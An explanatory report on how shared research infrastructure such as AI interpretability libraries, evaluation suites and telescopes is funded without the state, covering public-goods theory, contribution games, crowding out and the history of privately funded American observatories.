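# How Shared Research Infrastructure Is Sustained Without State Provision

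## What is shared research infrastructure, and when is it a public good?

Shared research infrastructure is the equipment, data and software that many research groups use and that no single group has to pay for. It includes telescopes, databases, software libraries and the sets of tests researchers use to evaluate AI models. Governments pay for much of it. The rest depends on donors, companies, universities and volunteers. Economists have long doubted that such arrangements can last, because when everyone may use a good, each user has a reason to let somebody else pay.

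A small example is TransformerLens, an interpretability library that anyone may download. The software lets researchers read and alter the internal activity of an AI model. A researcher loads a language model, runs a sentence through it and records the numbers the model computes while producing its answer. She can then delete or replace some of those numbers and see how the answer changes. Neel Nanda wrote the library after he left the AI company Anthropic, because the free tools he found outside the company frustrated him.

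By the middle of 2025 Nanda had moved on, and the project's front page, in a copy from June of that year at Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, named one maintainer, Bryce Meyer. A maintainer reviews changes, fixes faults and publishes new versions. Meyer was then asking for donations on Manifund, a website where donors pick projects to fund, so that he could go on doing this. One supporter wrote there that more than 500 public code repositories relied on the library, some of them from Meta's research arm and from well-known AI safety organisations. (The library has since gained a second maintainer, Jonah Larson.)

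Meta could easily afford to pay Meyer, but it gets the library whether it pays or not, and so does everyone else who uses it. Economists call it free riding when someone uses a shared good and leaves others to pay for it. A charity or a government could pay instead. Meyer could also charge for the library, but that would make it a different kind of good, probably with far fewer users.

### Four kinds of good

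Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is non-rival if one person's use does not reduce what is left for others. It is non-excludable if keeping non-payers from using it is impossible or very expensive. Paul Samuelson built his definition of collective goods on the first property in 1954, and Richard Musgrave proposed the second in 1959, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*. A good can have both properties, either one alone, or neither, so there are four types.

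| | Excludable | Non-excludable |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | Private good: a laboratory reagent | Common-pool good: telescope time |
| Non-rival | Club good: a subscription database | Public good: a published proof |

A public good in this sense has both properties, no matter who pays for it. A private person can therefore produce one, and the goods a state provides can be private.

A reagent is clearly not a public good. A laboratory that uses up a vial of antibody leaves none for the next laboratory, and the supplier ships only to customers who pay. A mathematical proof is the opposite on both counts. Joseph Stiglitz uses a theorem as his example in *Knowledge as a Global Public Good* because a teacher who passes it on still has it, and because nobody can practically stop a reader from knowing it. This holds only if the proof has been made public, since a proof kept in a locked drawer is fully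 excludable.

Like the proof, a subscription database is non-rival, because a thousand people can search the same records at once, but the publisher can shut out any university that has not paid. Economists call this a club good, after the theory of clubs that James Buchanan published in 1965. Members share the cost, so each new member makes the good cheaper for the others. But *Public Goods & Club Goods* (McNutt, 1998) explains that beyond some size, new members begin to crowd the old ones and the good becomes partly rival.

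Observing time on the James Webb Space Telescope is a common-pool good, meaning that it is rival but open to people who have not paid for it. An hour that one team uses is unavailable to every other team, and demand far exceeds supply. For the fifth yearly round of observing, astronomers requested 99,782 hours and received 8,009 (STScI, *JWST Cycle 5 Proposal Selection*, 2026). STScI, the institute that runs the telescope's science programme, invites proposals from organisations of every category, domestic and foreign, so applicants need not belong to a country that paid for the telescope.

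The standard textbook example of a common-pool good is a fish stock, and the telescope resembles it only in part. It is hard to fence off an ocean but easy to keep astronomers off a telescope. The selection committee turned down more than nine proposals in ten, but it does not reject proposals for failing to pay. STScI could in principle auction the hours, which would make them a private good like the reagent. So the category telescope time falls into depends on a policy, while for fish it depends mostly on physics.

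### How a licence, a password or a date changes the type

The same telescope shows more clearly that people choose the type of a good. Its data are non-rival from the start, but STScI's *JWST Data Rights and Duplications* gives the observing team on most ordinary programmes sole use of them for 12 months by default. After that, anyone may download them from a public archive. The data are therefore a club good for a year and then become a public good, although the files themselves don't change. Lead investigators may waive the exclusive period (STScI, *Exclusive Access Period*), and some programmes never have one. *JWST Cycle 5 Science Highlights* (Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz, 2026) puts the share of observing hours with no exclusive period at 28%.

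The licence usually determines whether software is a public good. An author can keep code secret, sell it, or release it as open-source software, which *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) defines as software that anyone can freely access, use, modify and share under a licence of an approved kind. A research tool can be a public good even when access to the models it is used to study is restricted. TransformerLens is free to all, but some of the models that researchers want to open with it, including Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, load only for users who supply an access token.

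Whether people can be excluded from a good depends as much on law and technology as on the owner's wishes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, radio broadcasts were a standard example of a public good until digital technology let broadcasters exclude listeners. Cars are private goods partly because locks are cheap and the police pursue thieves. The same entry reports a more radical suggestion, which Tyler Cowen credits to Boudewijn Bouckaert, that some goods may be public *because* the state provides them, since nobody tries to develop a way to exclude people from something that is already free. The entry does not endorse this suggestion, which explains clean air poorly. It fits software better if the person giving the software away takes the place of the state. Access to code is easy to restrict, and companies often restrict it, but TransformerLens is non-excludable because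 Nanda gave it away.

Serving one more user of a non-rival good costs nothing, so if Meyer charged for access, any price would turn away some people who would have gained from the good, without saving anyone money. But a price of zero brings in no revenue to cover the cost of producing the good. McNutt describes this problem for non-rival goods in general. It is probably worse than usual for research tools, because the people a price would turn away (students, independent researchers, small groups without budgets) are the ones for whom Nanda says he built the library.

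### The code and the hours behind it

The library is really two goods, the code and Meyer's working time, though it has been treated as one so far. The code is non-rival because ten thousand people can download it without using it up, whereas Meyer's time is rival because an hour he spends on one user's fault report is an hour that another user does not get.

Nadia Eghbal, who has studied open-source projects for the Ford Foundation and worked at the code-hosting company GitHub, distinguishes finished code from its production in her 2020 book *Working in Public*. In the passage reproduced in *notes on eghbal working in public* (2020), she classes finished code as a public good and its production as a commons, in which the scarce resource is the maintainers' attention. Users can freely make demands on that attention and can exhaust it. *Learning from Open Source Communities* (Chokshi and Eghbal,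 2022) discusses why the label "open source" hides this distinction. An open-source licence sets the terms for using and passing on the code but doesn't determine who will maintain it.

The shortage of hours can be roughly measured for one evaluation suite, the other kind of AI safety tool that matters here. An evaluation suite is a collection of tests, with the code to run and score them, that measures what an AI model can do or tends to do. A test might ask a model to repair broken programs or check whether it will help with a cyberattack. Inspect Evals is a free suite that had more than 90 such evaluations in September 2025. Its users include the AI institutes of the British and American governments and METR, which tests the abilities of AI models. Its maintainers promised a first reply to any proposed change within three days. According to their funding request, Manifund's *Inspect Evals*,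 they needed at least 68 hours of engineering time to keep such promises four times in five, and they expected to have fewer than 45. These are the applicants' own figures, in an appeal for money, but they describe a shortage of engineering time that has no equivalent for the code, which does not run short.

### Creation and upkeep

A shared good needs continuing maintenance after it is made. Even software that nobody edits can stop working properly, because the software and models it works with change. Evaluations in the Inspect Evals collection have stopped working when software they depend on changed version. Others kept running but gave different results without anyone noticing, which is arguably worse for a measuring instrument. TransformerLens also needed continuing work, because whenever a company published a model with a new design, somebody had to rebuild part of that design inside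 the library and check it.

One person often builds a tool and another maintains it, with different people paying for each job. Nanda created TransformerLens for the kind of independent research he wanted to do, while Meyer, who maintained it later, needed a salary. Most tests in an evaluation suite begin as code for a research paper. The maintainers of Inspect Evals say that the original authors have too little incentive to do the slow work of checking and hardening that code afterwards, which is plausible because the paper is already out.

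Grant-makers seem to reinforce the split. The developers of pymatgen, a materials science library that academic volunteers have built over 15 years, complain in *pymatgen* (2026) that agencies strongly favour novel research over maintenance, which falls to a few core developers. *Perspectives on Sustainable Computational Science and Engineering* (2026) describes the same gap between funding for new software and funding for large established packages. People who write scientific software stand to gain from making this case, though, and some funding for maintenance does exist. *2024 NSF CSSI-Cybertraining-SCIPE PI Meeting August 12 to 13, 2024, Charlotte, NC* (2025) reports that leaders of software projects funded by the US National Science Foundation asked for grants to keep existing tools working, but acknowledged that the agency had recently added a funding track for that purpose.

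The distinction matters for any claim that a good was "privately funded", because private money may have paid to build it but not to keep it running for the next twenty years.

### Degrees of state involvement

Lighthouses are the most famous case in this literature, and they show why provision "without the state" is a matter of degree. John Stuart Mill argued in 1848 that nobody would build one for personal gain, since passing ships use the light without paying. Ronald Coase examined the British history in 1974 and found that many lighthouses had been privately owned. Their owners earned their income from dues that ships paid in port, where a ship could be refused a berth even if it could not be kept from using the light.

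Van Zandt (1993), in *Lessons of the Lighthouse*, replied that the government had done a good deal more than Coase acknowledged. According to a summary by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the owners needed official permission to build and had a monopoly, and the government set and collected their fees. Rosolino Candela and Vincent Geloso later offered a counter-example in *The Lightship in Economics*. A ship carrying a light was stationed at the Nore in the Thames estuary from 1731, and it made a profit without government help in collecting payment. This shows that a navigation light could cover its costs with less state support than the lighthouses had, though one lightship does not refute Van Zandt's claim, which was about lighthouses.

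Van Zandt concluded that the words "government" and "private" are too vague to be useful, because every good in an organised society involves the state somehow. The premise is right, but the conclusion throws away a real difference, that between a state that pays for a telescope and a state that merely enforces contracts. A scale keeps the difference. From most involvement to least:

1. Direct public money. The state pays out of taxes, by a grant or by employing the people who do the work. The Webb telescope is an example.
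2. Public contracts. The state buys a defined piece of work from a private body. Since January 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute has paid the organisation Arcadia Impact in this way to manage Inspect Evals.
3. Legal monopoly. The state need not pay anything, but it keeps competitors out, and it may fix or collect the fees as well. The British lighthouses belong here, and so does an invention under patent.
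4. Tax relief on gifts. A private donor chooses what to support and the state gives up tax on the gift. For a donor who can deduct a gift of $100 from income taxed at 30%, the gift costs $70, and the treasury bears the other $30.
5. No more than ordinary law. The state enforces property, contract and copyright for this good as it would for any other. The Nore lightship comes close.

Only the first two are state provision in the strict sense of being paid for out of taxes. The list is ordered by kind of state involvement, which is a poor guide to how much the support is worth, since a monopoly over a busy shipping lane could easily be worth more than a small grant.

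A good can also be at several points on the scale at once. In the autumn of 2025, Inspect Evals had its government contract and was also asking private donors for $50,000 to cover what the contract did not. Open-source software in general has been moving up the scale. *Measuring the Invisible* (2026) lists small donations, commercial funding and public funding as the three ways of paying for it, and finds that states have become key funders, largely because they are concerned about security and their independence from foreign technology.

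Volunteer work is the hardest kind of support to classify as state or non-state. The academics who built pymatgen used time they could have spent on teaching and their own papers, and officially nobody paid them for it. But if a volunteer writes code during hours covered by a public university salary, taxpayers have paid for part of the library, even though nobody decided that they should.

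## Why do people pay too little for goods that everyone can use?

People pay too little for shared goods because each person compares the full cost with only their own share of the benefit. Suppose one more hour of Meyer's work on TransformerLens costs $60 and thirty laboratories would each gain $5 from it. Together they would gain $150, so the hour is worth buying. But no laboratory will pay $60 to gain $5, so the hour won't be funded unless they find a way to pay jointly.

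Samuelson turned this into a rule in 1954. A group should buy more of a public good as long as the users' marginal benefits, added together, exceed the marginal cost, and it should stop when the two are equal. (A marginal benefit is what one user gains from one more unit. The marginal cost is what that unit costs to produce.) With n users and an amount G of the good, the rule is:

MB₁(G) + MB₂(G) + … + MBₙ(G) = MC(G)

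The rule adds up all users' benefits because the good is non-rival. With a private good such as a reagent, each laboratory buys until its own marginal benefit equals the price.

Samuelson's rule determines how much of a shared good to provide, but not how to raise the money for it. Applying the rule requires knowing how much each laboratory would gain. A laboratory that expects to be charged in proportion to the gain it reports has a reason to understate that gain, a problem Samuelson himself pointed out.

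### A contribution game

A simple game shows how far voluntary giving falls short. Each of n donors has an income of 100 and divides it between her own consumption, x, and a gift to a shared good. Every donor benefits from the total of all gifts, G, and has utility x times G. This utility function keeps the arithmetic short. Barbieri and Malueg (2014) point out in *Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods* that it is a special case of the standard model of voluntary giving.

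Two donors, Ann and Ben, each divide 100 between their own consumption, x, and a gift to a shared good, with G as the total of both gifts. Each wants to make x times G as large as possible. If Ann moves a little money from consumption to her gift, x falls and G rises by the same amount. This raises x times G as long as x is larger than G, so she keeps giving until her consumption equals the total. Ben does the same. When both give 33.3, each consumes 66.7 and the total is also 66.7, so neither can gain by changing their gift alone. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium.

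Samuelson's rule requires larger gifts than Ann and Ben make at the equilibrium. Under the rule, the donors' marginal benefits from the shared good must add up to the cost of one more unit, which is 1. Measured in consumption, a donor's marginal benefit is x divided by G, which equals 1 for both Ann and Ben at the equilibrium, so the sum is 2. *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017) finds the same gap for two donors. To bring the sum down to 1, the donors' combined consumption must equal their total gifts, so half of their joint income of 200 should go to the shared good. Each would then give 50 and have a utility of 5,000 instead of 4,444.

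They could agree to do this, but the agreement would not hold by itself. If Ann gives 50, Ben does best by giving 25, which gets him 75 × 75 = 5,625. Ann then gets 50 × 75 = 3,750, less than she had before the agreement.

With n donors, each gives 100/(n+1), while the efficient total is 50n.

| Donors | Each gives | Total gifts | Efficient total | Share of efficient total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100 | 67% |
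| 10 | 9.1 | 90.9 | 500 | 18% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99.0 | 5,000 | 2% |

Everybody here gives something, even while free riding. The total rises as donors join but never passes 100, the income of a single donor, while the amount worth having grows with every new user. Buchholz, Cornes and Peters (2004) likewise find the shortfall particularly serious in large economies. This is a problem for research tools, because a library that succeeds gains users.

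### Neutrality and crowding out

In this model, within limits, total contributions do not rise when money is moved towards more generous people or when the state contributes.

If 10 moves from Ben to Ann, her income becomes 110 and his becomes 90. Each still gives until their own consumption equals the total given. Ann now gives 43.3 and Ben 23.3, so the total is still 66.7, and each still consumes 66.7. Ann has given the whole extra 10 to the shared good, and Ben has cut his gift by the 10 he lost.

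Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution*, proved that this holds well beyond the example, even when donors have quite different tastes and some normally give away more of each extra pound than others. He argued that a giver's private consumption depends only on prices and the total of the shared good. When all the givers' budgets are added together, that total therefore depends on their combined income, not on how the income is divided among them. Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian extended the result in *On the private provision of public goods* (1986), and economists now call it neutrality.

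The same arithmetic applies to taxes. If the government takes 10 each from Ann and Ben and spends the 20 on the shared good, their combined gifts fall from 66.7 to 46.7, and the total stays at 66.7. This is complete crowding out, in which each unit of tax money displaces one unit of gifts. Once the tax exceeds 33.3 each, Ann and Ben no longer give anything, so further taxes raise the total. A tax of 50 each produces the efficient 100, but the first 66.7 of that money only replaces what they were already giving.

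Money from outside the group is a little more effective. If 20 comes from people who were not giving, Ann and Ben cut their gifts by 13.3 and the total rises by 6.7. With ten donors, the total rises by only 1.8. The arithmetic is the same whether the outsider is a government or a foundation.

Neutrality holds only if everyone whose income changes already gives and nobody loses more than she was giving. Real cases often break these conditions. If 40 is transferred from Ben to Ann, he stops giving. Ann, with 140, gives 70, so the total rises from 66.7 to 70. Reversing the transfer makes incomes more equal but lowers the total. Andreoni and Kanbur (2007), in *Twenty surprising years of BBV*, count this among the results that startled economists when the 1986 paper appeared.

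Taking money from people who give nothing and transferring it to a richer donor can even make everyone better off. Suppose one donor has an income of 200 and five other people have 50 each. The donor gives 100, and the other five give nothing because their incomes are below the total given. If each of the five then transfers 1 to the donor, she raises her gift to 102.5. Her utility rises, and that of each of the five goes from 5,000 to 5,022.5. Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler found this possibility, according to *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, a review of the neutrality literature by Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020). The transfer has to be collective, because any one of the five who paid alone would be worse off.

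Warr's proof covers a single shared good and doesn't carry over directly to several. Its result can still hold if some donors give to more than one good. In an example from Faias and colleagues, one person gives to good A, a second to both A and B, and a third only to B. When income moves from the first person to the third, the second shifts her giving from B towards A, and the total for each good stays the same. Donors to research tools might be linked in this way if a few large foundations support many projects. If each donor knows only one project, a transfer between them would change what gets built.

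*Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that neutrality fails if givers take into account how their gifts change the relative prices of private goods. That may matter when the givers are countries, but donations to a code library don't change prices. Uncertainty about other people's incomes seems more relevant to software. Barbieri and Malueg find that, under this uncertainty, a tax can reduce gifts by less than, exactly, or more than the amount of the tax.

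When incomes are unequal, an efficient arrangement can also leave the people who give least worse off than they were under voluntary giving. The Swedish economist Erik Lindahl proposed charging each user a price equal to their own marginal benefit, which in the game produces the efficient total of 100. Suppose Ann has 120 and Ben has 80. Under voluntary giving, Ann gives 53.3 and Ben gives 13.3, and both end up with a utility of 4,444. Lindahl's prices would leave Ben with 4,000, so he would have an honest reason to vote against them. Buchholz and colleagues show that everybody gains from Lindahl's scheme if incomes are not too unequal or if there are many participants.

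### Warm glow

James Andreoni thought these results were evidence against the model. In *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, Andreoni (1988) showed that the fraction of people who give in the model shrinks towards zero as the economy grows. In the game, a donor gives her income minus the total, so anyone whose income is below the total gives nothing. As more people join, the total rises towards the highest income, until only the richest still give. Yet most American households gave something to charity at the time. Bernheim (1986) had already argued that economists could no longer assume that people care about their gifts only for what they add to the total.

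Andreoni addressed this problem by assuming that people also enjoy giving. *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990) lists social pressure, guilt, sympathy and the wish for a "warm glow" as possible motives. All of these depend on the donor's own gift, so the warm glow is what this report calls a private benefit, and another person's money is no longer a perfect substitute for hers.

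To see how much difference this makes, suppose Ann's utility is x times G times her own gift. This formula assumes a strong glow, and a different one would change the exact figures. The table shows how much private gifts fall when an outsider pays 20 towards the shared good.

| | Two donors | Ten donors |
|---|---|---|
| Donors care only about the total | 13.3 (67%) | 18.2 (91%) |
| Donors also enjoy their own gift | 2.4 (12%) | 0.8 (4%) |

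As the number of donors grows, crowding out approaches 100% in the first row and zero in the second. With many donors, the total is already so large that adding to it hardly matters to anybody, so the only motive left is the pleasure of giving, which outside money does not reduce. Ribar and Wilhelm (2002), in *Altruistic and Joy-of-Giving Motivations in Charitable Behavior*, proved that with very many donors crowding out tends to one extreme or the other, except by coincidence. *Andreoni-Mcguire Algorithm and the Limits of Warm-Glow Giving* shows that crowding out in a large economy is complete if every donor would stop giving once others had given enough, and zero if a sizeable fraction of people would never stop.

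Ribar and Wilhelm also studied real gifts, to 125 American relief and development organisations between 1986 and 1992. Donors in the United States get no material benefit from famine relief abroad, so their gifts are a fairly good test of motive. Ribar and Wilhelm found little sign that government money, or money given to similar charities, displaced private gifts. Laboratory experiments and the history of American poor relief in the 1930s had both pointed to sizeable displacement. They suggest that the experimental results can also be correct, since the groups were small. This explanation fits the table but not the 1930s, when there were many donors. How much public grants displace private gifts to science would have to be measured separately.

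Warm glow reduces the shortfall but does not remove it. In the version of the game with warm glow, ten donors give 524 in total, but 667 would be best for them. The theory also does not specify which gifts please the giver. If donors enjoy founding a library more than paying somebody to answer fault reports, warm glow will increase funding for creation more than for upkeep.

### Olson on group size and large stakes

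Mancur Olson, an American economist, argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that whether a group still manages to supply itself with a shared good depends on how much of the benefit goes to a single member. Suppose an evaluation suite costs $100,000 a year to run. One company gains $150,000 a year from it, and forty small research groups gain $5,000 each. The company will pay for the whole suite, and the forty groups will use it for free. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged".

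He also noticed that the small members of these groups tend to exploit the large one. Likewise, in the contribution game, when Ann had 110 and Ben had 90, she gave almost twice as much as he did, and they ended with the same consumption.

The arrangement is fragile because it depends on how much one member gains. If the company's gain drops to $80,000, perhaps because it has built its own tests, no user will pay for the suite alone, even though it is still worth $280,000 a year to its users combined, nearly three times what it costs.

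Olson argued that groups without a large member secure contributions through selective incentives, which are private benefits for those who contribute or penalties for those who do not. In his account, American doctors joined the American Medical Association for benefits that only members received, such as its journals and help in defending malpractice suits, rather than to support its lobbying. The lobbying, which helped every doctor, was a by-product. In Justin Johnson's later model of open-source software, programmers also act for private benefit, writing code when their own use of it justifies the effort.

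Olson's best-known claim, that large groups do worse than small ones, needs qualifying. In the game, ten donors give more in total than two (90.9 against 66.7), but a much smaller share of the efficient amount. Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell argued in 1988 that Olson's claim holds for rival goods, where each new member leaves less for the others, but can reverse for non-rival ones. If a good costs the same however many people use it, a larger group is more likely to contain somebody who wants it enough to pay for it. A library with 500 dependent projects is therefore more likely to find a rich patron than a library with five, but that patron may not pay for as much as all 500 would like.

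### The volunteer's dilemma

Some shared goods need only one person to act. If one person fixes a fault in a software library, everybody benefits. Andreas Diekmann, a German sociologist, called this the volunteer's dilemma in 1985. Each of n people gains b if at least one of them acts, and anyone who acts loses c, which is less than b. Each person would therefore rather act than leave the job undone, but would prefer that somebody else did it.

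If the group has agreed on who will act, there is no dilemma. Without such an agreement, and with nothing to tell the members apart, in equilibrium each member acts with some probability. Let q be the probability that a person does *not* act. Acting brings b − c for certain. Waiting brings b unless all the other n − 1 people also wait, so on average it brings b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹). People are willing to leave the choice to chance only if the two are equal, which gives q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). The probability that nobody acts is therefore qⁿ, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

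Suppose the cost of acting, c, is a tenth of the benefit, b. With two people, each acts 90% of the time, and the fault goes unfixed in 1% of cases. With ten people, each acts only about 23% of the time, so the fault goes unfixed more often, in 7.7% of cases. As the group grows further, the risk approaches 10%.

Experiments support only part of this prediction. Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Angela Smith ran the game in 2017 with groups of different sizes. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as Diekmann's formula predicts, but cases in which nobody volunteered became rarer, which contradicts it. Large groups of users may therefore be better at fixing faults than the formula implies. The formula also assumes that the job takes everyone the same effort. In a research library, perhaps three people understand the broken part. If one of them is the named maintainer, the other two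 will usually wait for him, which solves the coordination problem but leaves the work to one person.

### Best shots and weakest links

Most of the goods discussed so far depend on the total contributed, so a pound from Ann counts the same as a pound from Ben. Jack Hirshleifer, another American economist, argued in 1983 that many shared goods do not work like this. For some, only the best single effort counts. If several batteries fire at an incoming missile, for example, one hit is enough. Others are only as good as the weakest effort. If families on a low island each build the stretch of sea wall in front of their own land, the height of the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods.

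In the contribution game this changes a great deal. Let G be the sum of gifts, then the largest single gift, then the smallest.

| What counts as G | Two donors: reached / efficient | Ten donors: reached / efficient |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of gifts | 66.7 / 100 | 90.9 / 500 |
| Largest gift | 50 / 100 | 50 / 500 |
| Smallest gift | up to 50 / 50 | up to 50 / 50 |

With a best-shot good, one donor gives 50 and everybody else gives nothing, however large the group. The efficient amount is far more than she can afford, so the others would have to give her their money to reach it. A research grant does roughly this by pooling many people's money to fund one team.

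With a weakest-link good, a donor doesn't benefit from free riding, because giving less than the others reduces the whole good, including her own share. Each donor will match the others at any level up to 50. Mistrust can still keep contributions low, because if everybody expects the others to give 10, everybody gives 10. Hirshleifer concluded that as groups grow, underprovision gets much worse for best-shot goods but stays moderate for weakest-link goods.

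Creating a research tool looks like a best-shot problem, because once one good library for studying language models exists, a second, slightly worse one adds little. A funder should therefore back the strongest team, and the main risks are that nobody starts or that several groups build the same thing.

I think upkeep is only partly a weakest-link problem. That description fits a chain of programs that depend on one another, where one broken package at the bottom can break everything above it, no matter how well people look after the rest. For a single tool, upkeep is closer to a sum of everyone's work. Inspect Evals was short of engineering hours, and an hour from one competent engineer could replace an hour from another. Each separate fault is also a small volunteer's dilemma, in which one person's fix is enough for everyone, but each person would rather someone else did it.

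Even where upkeep depends on the weakest link, Hirshleifer's optimism doesn't apply to shared software. His islanders maintain their own stretch of wall because they live behind it. The person who maintains a small package deep in the chain may have no use for the programs built on it, and may not know they exist. If so, she loses nothing when they break and has no reason to match anyone else's effort. The users of those programs lose a lot, but they don't maintain the package.

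### What people do in laboratories

Economists and sociologists have tested these ideas since the 1970s, mostly with students and small sums of money. In a common design, four people each receive 20 tokens and decide in private how many to put into a shared pot. A token is worth 1 to a player who keeps it. A token in the pot is worth 0.4 to each of the four, or 1.6 in all. Each player earns 32 if everybody contributes everything and 20 if nobody contributes anything. A player who keeps all her tokens while the other three contribute all of theirs earns 44, and the others earn 24 each. Unlike in Ann and Ben's game, a player who wants only money does best by giving nothing, whatever the others do.

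People give much more than that. In games played once, and in the first round of repeated games, contributions usually average between 40% and 60% of the tokens. Marwell and Ruth Ames found an exception in 1981, when economics graduate students gave only about 20%.

In repeated public goods games, giving is usually well below its starting level after ten rounds, and many players give nothing. Players learning that it pays to keep their tokens does not easily explain this decline. In a 1988 experiment, Andreoni announced after the tenth round that the game would start again, and contributions jumped back up among players who stayed in the same group. Confusion still explains part of the early giving. In a 1995 experiment, Andreoni paid players by their rank within the group, which removed any gain from cooperating. By comparing the results with those of the ordinary game, he estimated that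 about half of the cooperation in the ordinary game came from people who understood that free riding paid and gave anyway, and the rest from people who had misread the incentives.

A player's own stake affects contributions more than group size does. When Mark Isaac and James Walker ran groups of four in 1988, players gave roughly a fifth of their tokens if each token given returned 0.30 to every member, and more than half if it returned 0.75. In later experiments with Arlington Williams, groups of 40 and 100 did not contribute a smaller share than small groups did. This result fits poorly with the simple game, in which each donor's gift shrinks from 33.3 to 9.1 as the group grows from two to ten, and better with Olson's emphasis on stakes.

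*Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* tested Warr's neutrality theorem by unexpectedly changing players' incomes partway through an experiment. Total contributions stayed about the same, as the theorem predicts, but individual players changed their contributions by less than the theory required.

The best explanation for the decline over rounds is conditional cooperation, meaning that people give if others do. In 2001, Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr asked 44 students to fill in a table stating how much they would give for each possible average gift by the other three members of their group. Half of them gave more when the others gave more, and about 30% were free riders, who gave nothing regardless. Most of the conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than the others' average. When such people play together repeatedly, they give slightly less each round than the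 previous round's average, so gifts would fall even without the free riders, who speed up the decline.

Sugden (1984), in *Reciprocity*, built a theory on a similar idea. His examples of goods that volunteers supply include lifeboats and blood donation. In his model, each person feels obliged to give if others give what that person thinks proper. Faias and colleagues explain that the result is efficient if everyone agrees on the proper amount. If people disagree, the group gives too little. Conditional cooperators also have reason to like assurance contracts, which return everyone's money if too few people pledge.

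Punishment can stop contributions from declining. In a 2000 study, Fehr and Gächter let players see each other's contributions and pay to reduce each other's earnings. When the same four people played together for ten rounds, contributions rose to about 90% of their tokens by the last round. Without punishment, they fell to roughly a fifth. Players paid to punish even when groups changed every round and they could not expect to benefit if the people they punished contributed more later.

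Punishing is expensive, though, and in short games the cost can cancel out the gain. When Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton let groups play for fifty rounds, the gain was larger than the cost. The benefit also depends on whom people punish. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter repeated the experiment in 16 cities in 2008, and in some of them players also punished the people who gave most. With punishment available, contributions averaged about 18 of 20 tokens in Boston and under 6 in Athens.

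Punishment is easier in the laboratory than in free software because players know who is in the group and see exactly what each member gave. But anyone can download TransformerLens without telling Meyer, who can see the public projects that depend on it but not companies' private code.

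## How did private donors pay for basic science?

Private sources supplied 96.6% of the money spent on observatories in the United States between 1820 and 1940, according to *The Long Space Age* (Salter, 2017), a review of the economist Alexander MacDonald's book of the same name. The donors gave away fortunes, and several put their names on what they funded, whereas players in laboratory experiments risk a few dollars and hardly anyone learns what they gave.

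President John Quincy Adams had wanted the federal government to pay for observatories. In 1825 he complained to Congress that Europe had more than 100 of them, which he called "light-houses of the skies", while the United States had none. Congress turned him down, according to another review of the book, The Space Review's *The Long Space Age*. Cities then began to build observatories by subscription. In the 1840s the astronomer Ormsby Mitchel gave lantern-slide lectures to the citizens of Cincinnati and urged them to outdo the Russian tsar. Their subscriptions bought the second-largest telescope in the world and gave each subscriber the right to look through it, which made the telescope a club good. In an interview that The Planetary Society's *Space Policy Edition* (2026) rebroadcast, MacDonald compares the scheme to Kickstarter.

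### Who paid for the great telescopes

By the late nineteenth century, rich individuals had largely replaced the subscribers. James Lick, who had made his money in Californian land, gave $700,000 for an observatory on Mount Hamilton, which opened in 1888 with the largest telescope of its day. The observatory belonged to the University of California, a state university, so its upkeep depended partly on politicians. In *The Industrialization of American Astronomy, 1880-1940*, Lankford and Slavings describe William Campbell, the observatory's director from 1901, as skilled at dealing with the state legislature.

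The president of the new University of Chicago and George Ellery Hale, then a 24-year-old astronomer, asked the Chicago streetcar magnate Charles Yerkes to pay for a bigger observatory than Lick's, according to UC Santa Cruz. Yerkes gave several hundred thousand dollars. The university then had to run the observatory, which employed engineers and clerks as well as astronomers.

Hale soon wanted clearer skies than those above the Yerkes Observatory in Wisconsin. His father gave him a 60-inch mirror, and he spent $30,000 of his own money on the move to Mount Wilson in California, according to Invention & Technology's *Reflected Glory*. In 1904 the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a new research body, took over the costs. It also paid for most of the 100-inch telescope that followed in 1917, though a Los Angeles businessman, John Hooker, bought the mirror. Edwin Hubble later used this telescope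 to show that there are many galaxies.

To fund the 200-inch telescope on Palomar Mountain, Hale first sent a Rockefeller board the proof of a magazine article on large telescopes and asked only for a grant to find out how big a mirror anyone could make, according to Leverington in *Observatories and Telescopes of Modern Times*. In 1928 he got $6 million for the whole instrument, the largest grant the Rockefeller philanthropies had yet made. The first attempts at a mirror failed, and the telescope opened two decades later. It remained the world's largest until 1993, according to Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors. The California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and the Carnegie Institution ran it together.

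| Observatory | Main donor and gift | Equivalent share of US output today | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lick (1888) | James Lick, $700,000 | $1.2 to 1.5 billion | University of California |
| Yerkes (1897) | Charles Yerkes, several hundred thousand dollars | – | University of Chicago |
| Mount Wilson (1904) | Andrew Carnegie, through his institution, $1.4 million | $630 million | Carnegie Institution |
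| Palomar (1948) | Rockefeller philanthropies, $6 million | about $1 billion | Caltech and the Carnegie Institution |

The modern figures for Lick and Mount Wilson come from MacDonald. NASA's *Emerging Space* (2015) reproduces the lower Lick figure and the Mount Wilson figure from his doctoral thesis. The Palomar figure comes from the same method, using US output of about $100 billion a year in the late 1920s.

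In the lecture *The Long Space Age*, MacDonald (2014) converts old sums to modern equivalents in two ways. One follows the pay of production workers, because skilled labour is the main cost of an observatory. The other finds the sum that would be the same share of national output now. Salter reports that Lick's observatory comes to $188 million when MacDonald adjusts for purchasing power and more than $1.5 billion as a share of output. The smaller figure is the better guide to what the building would cost today. The larger one, which people quote when they compare Lick with NASA, shows how much of a much poorer country's income one man could direct to astronomy.

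### Endowments and grants

Lick and Yerkes each paid for an instrument and left a university to run it. Andrew Carnegie instead gave an endowment, a sum that the owner invests so as to spend only the income. In 1902, having just sold his steel company for $480 million, he founded the Carnegie Institution with $10 million in United States Steel bonds. At 5% interest, the bonds would yield $500,000 a year for as long as United States Steel kept paying.

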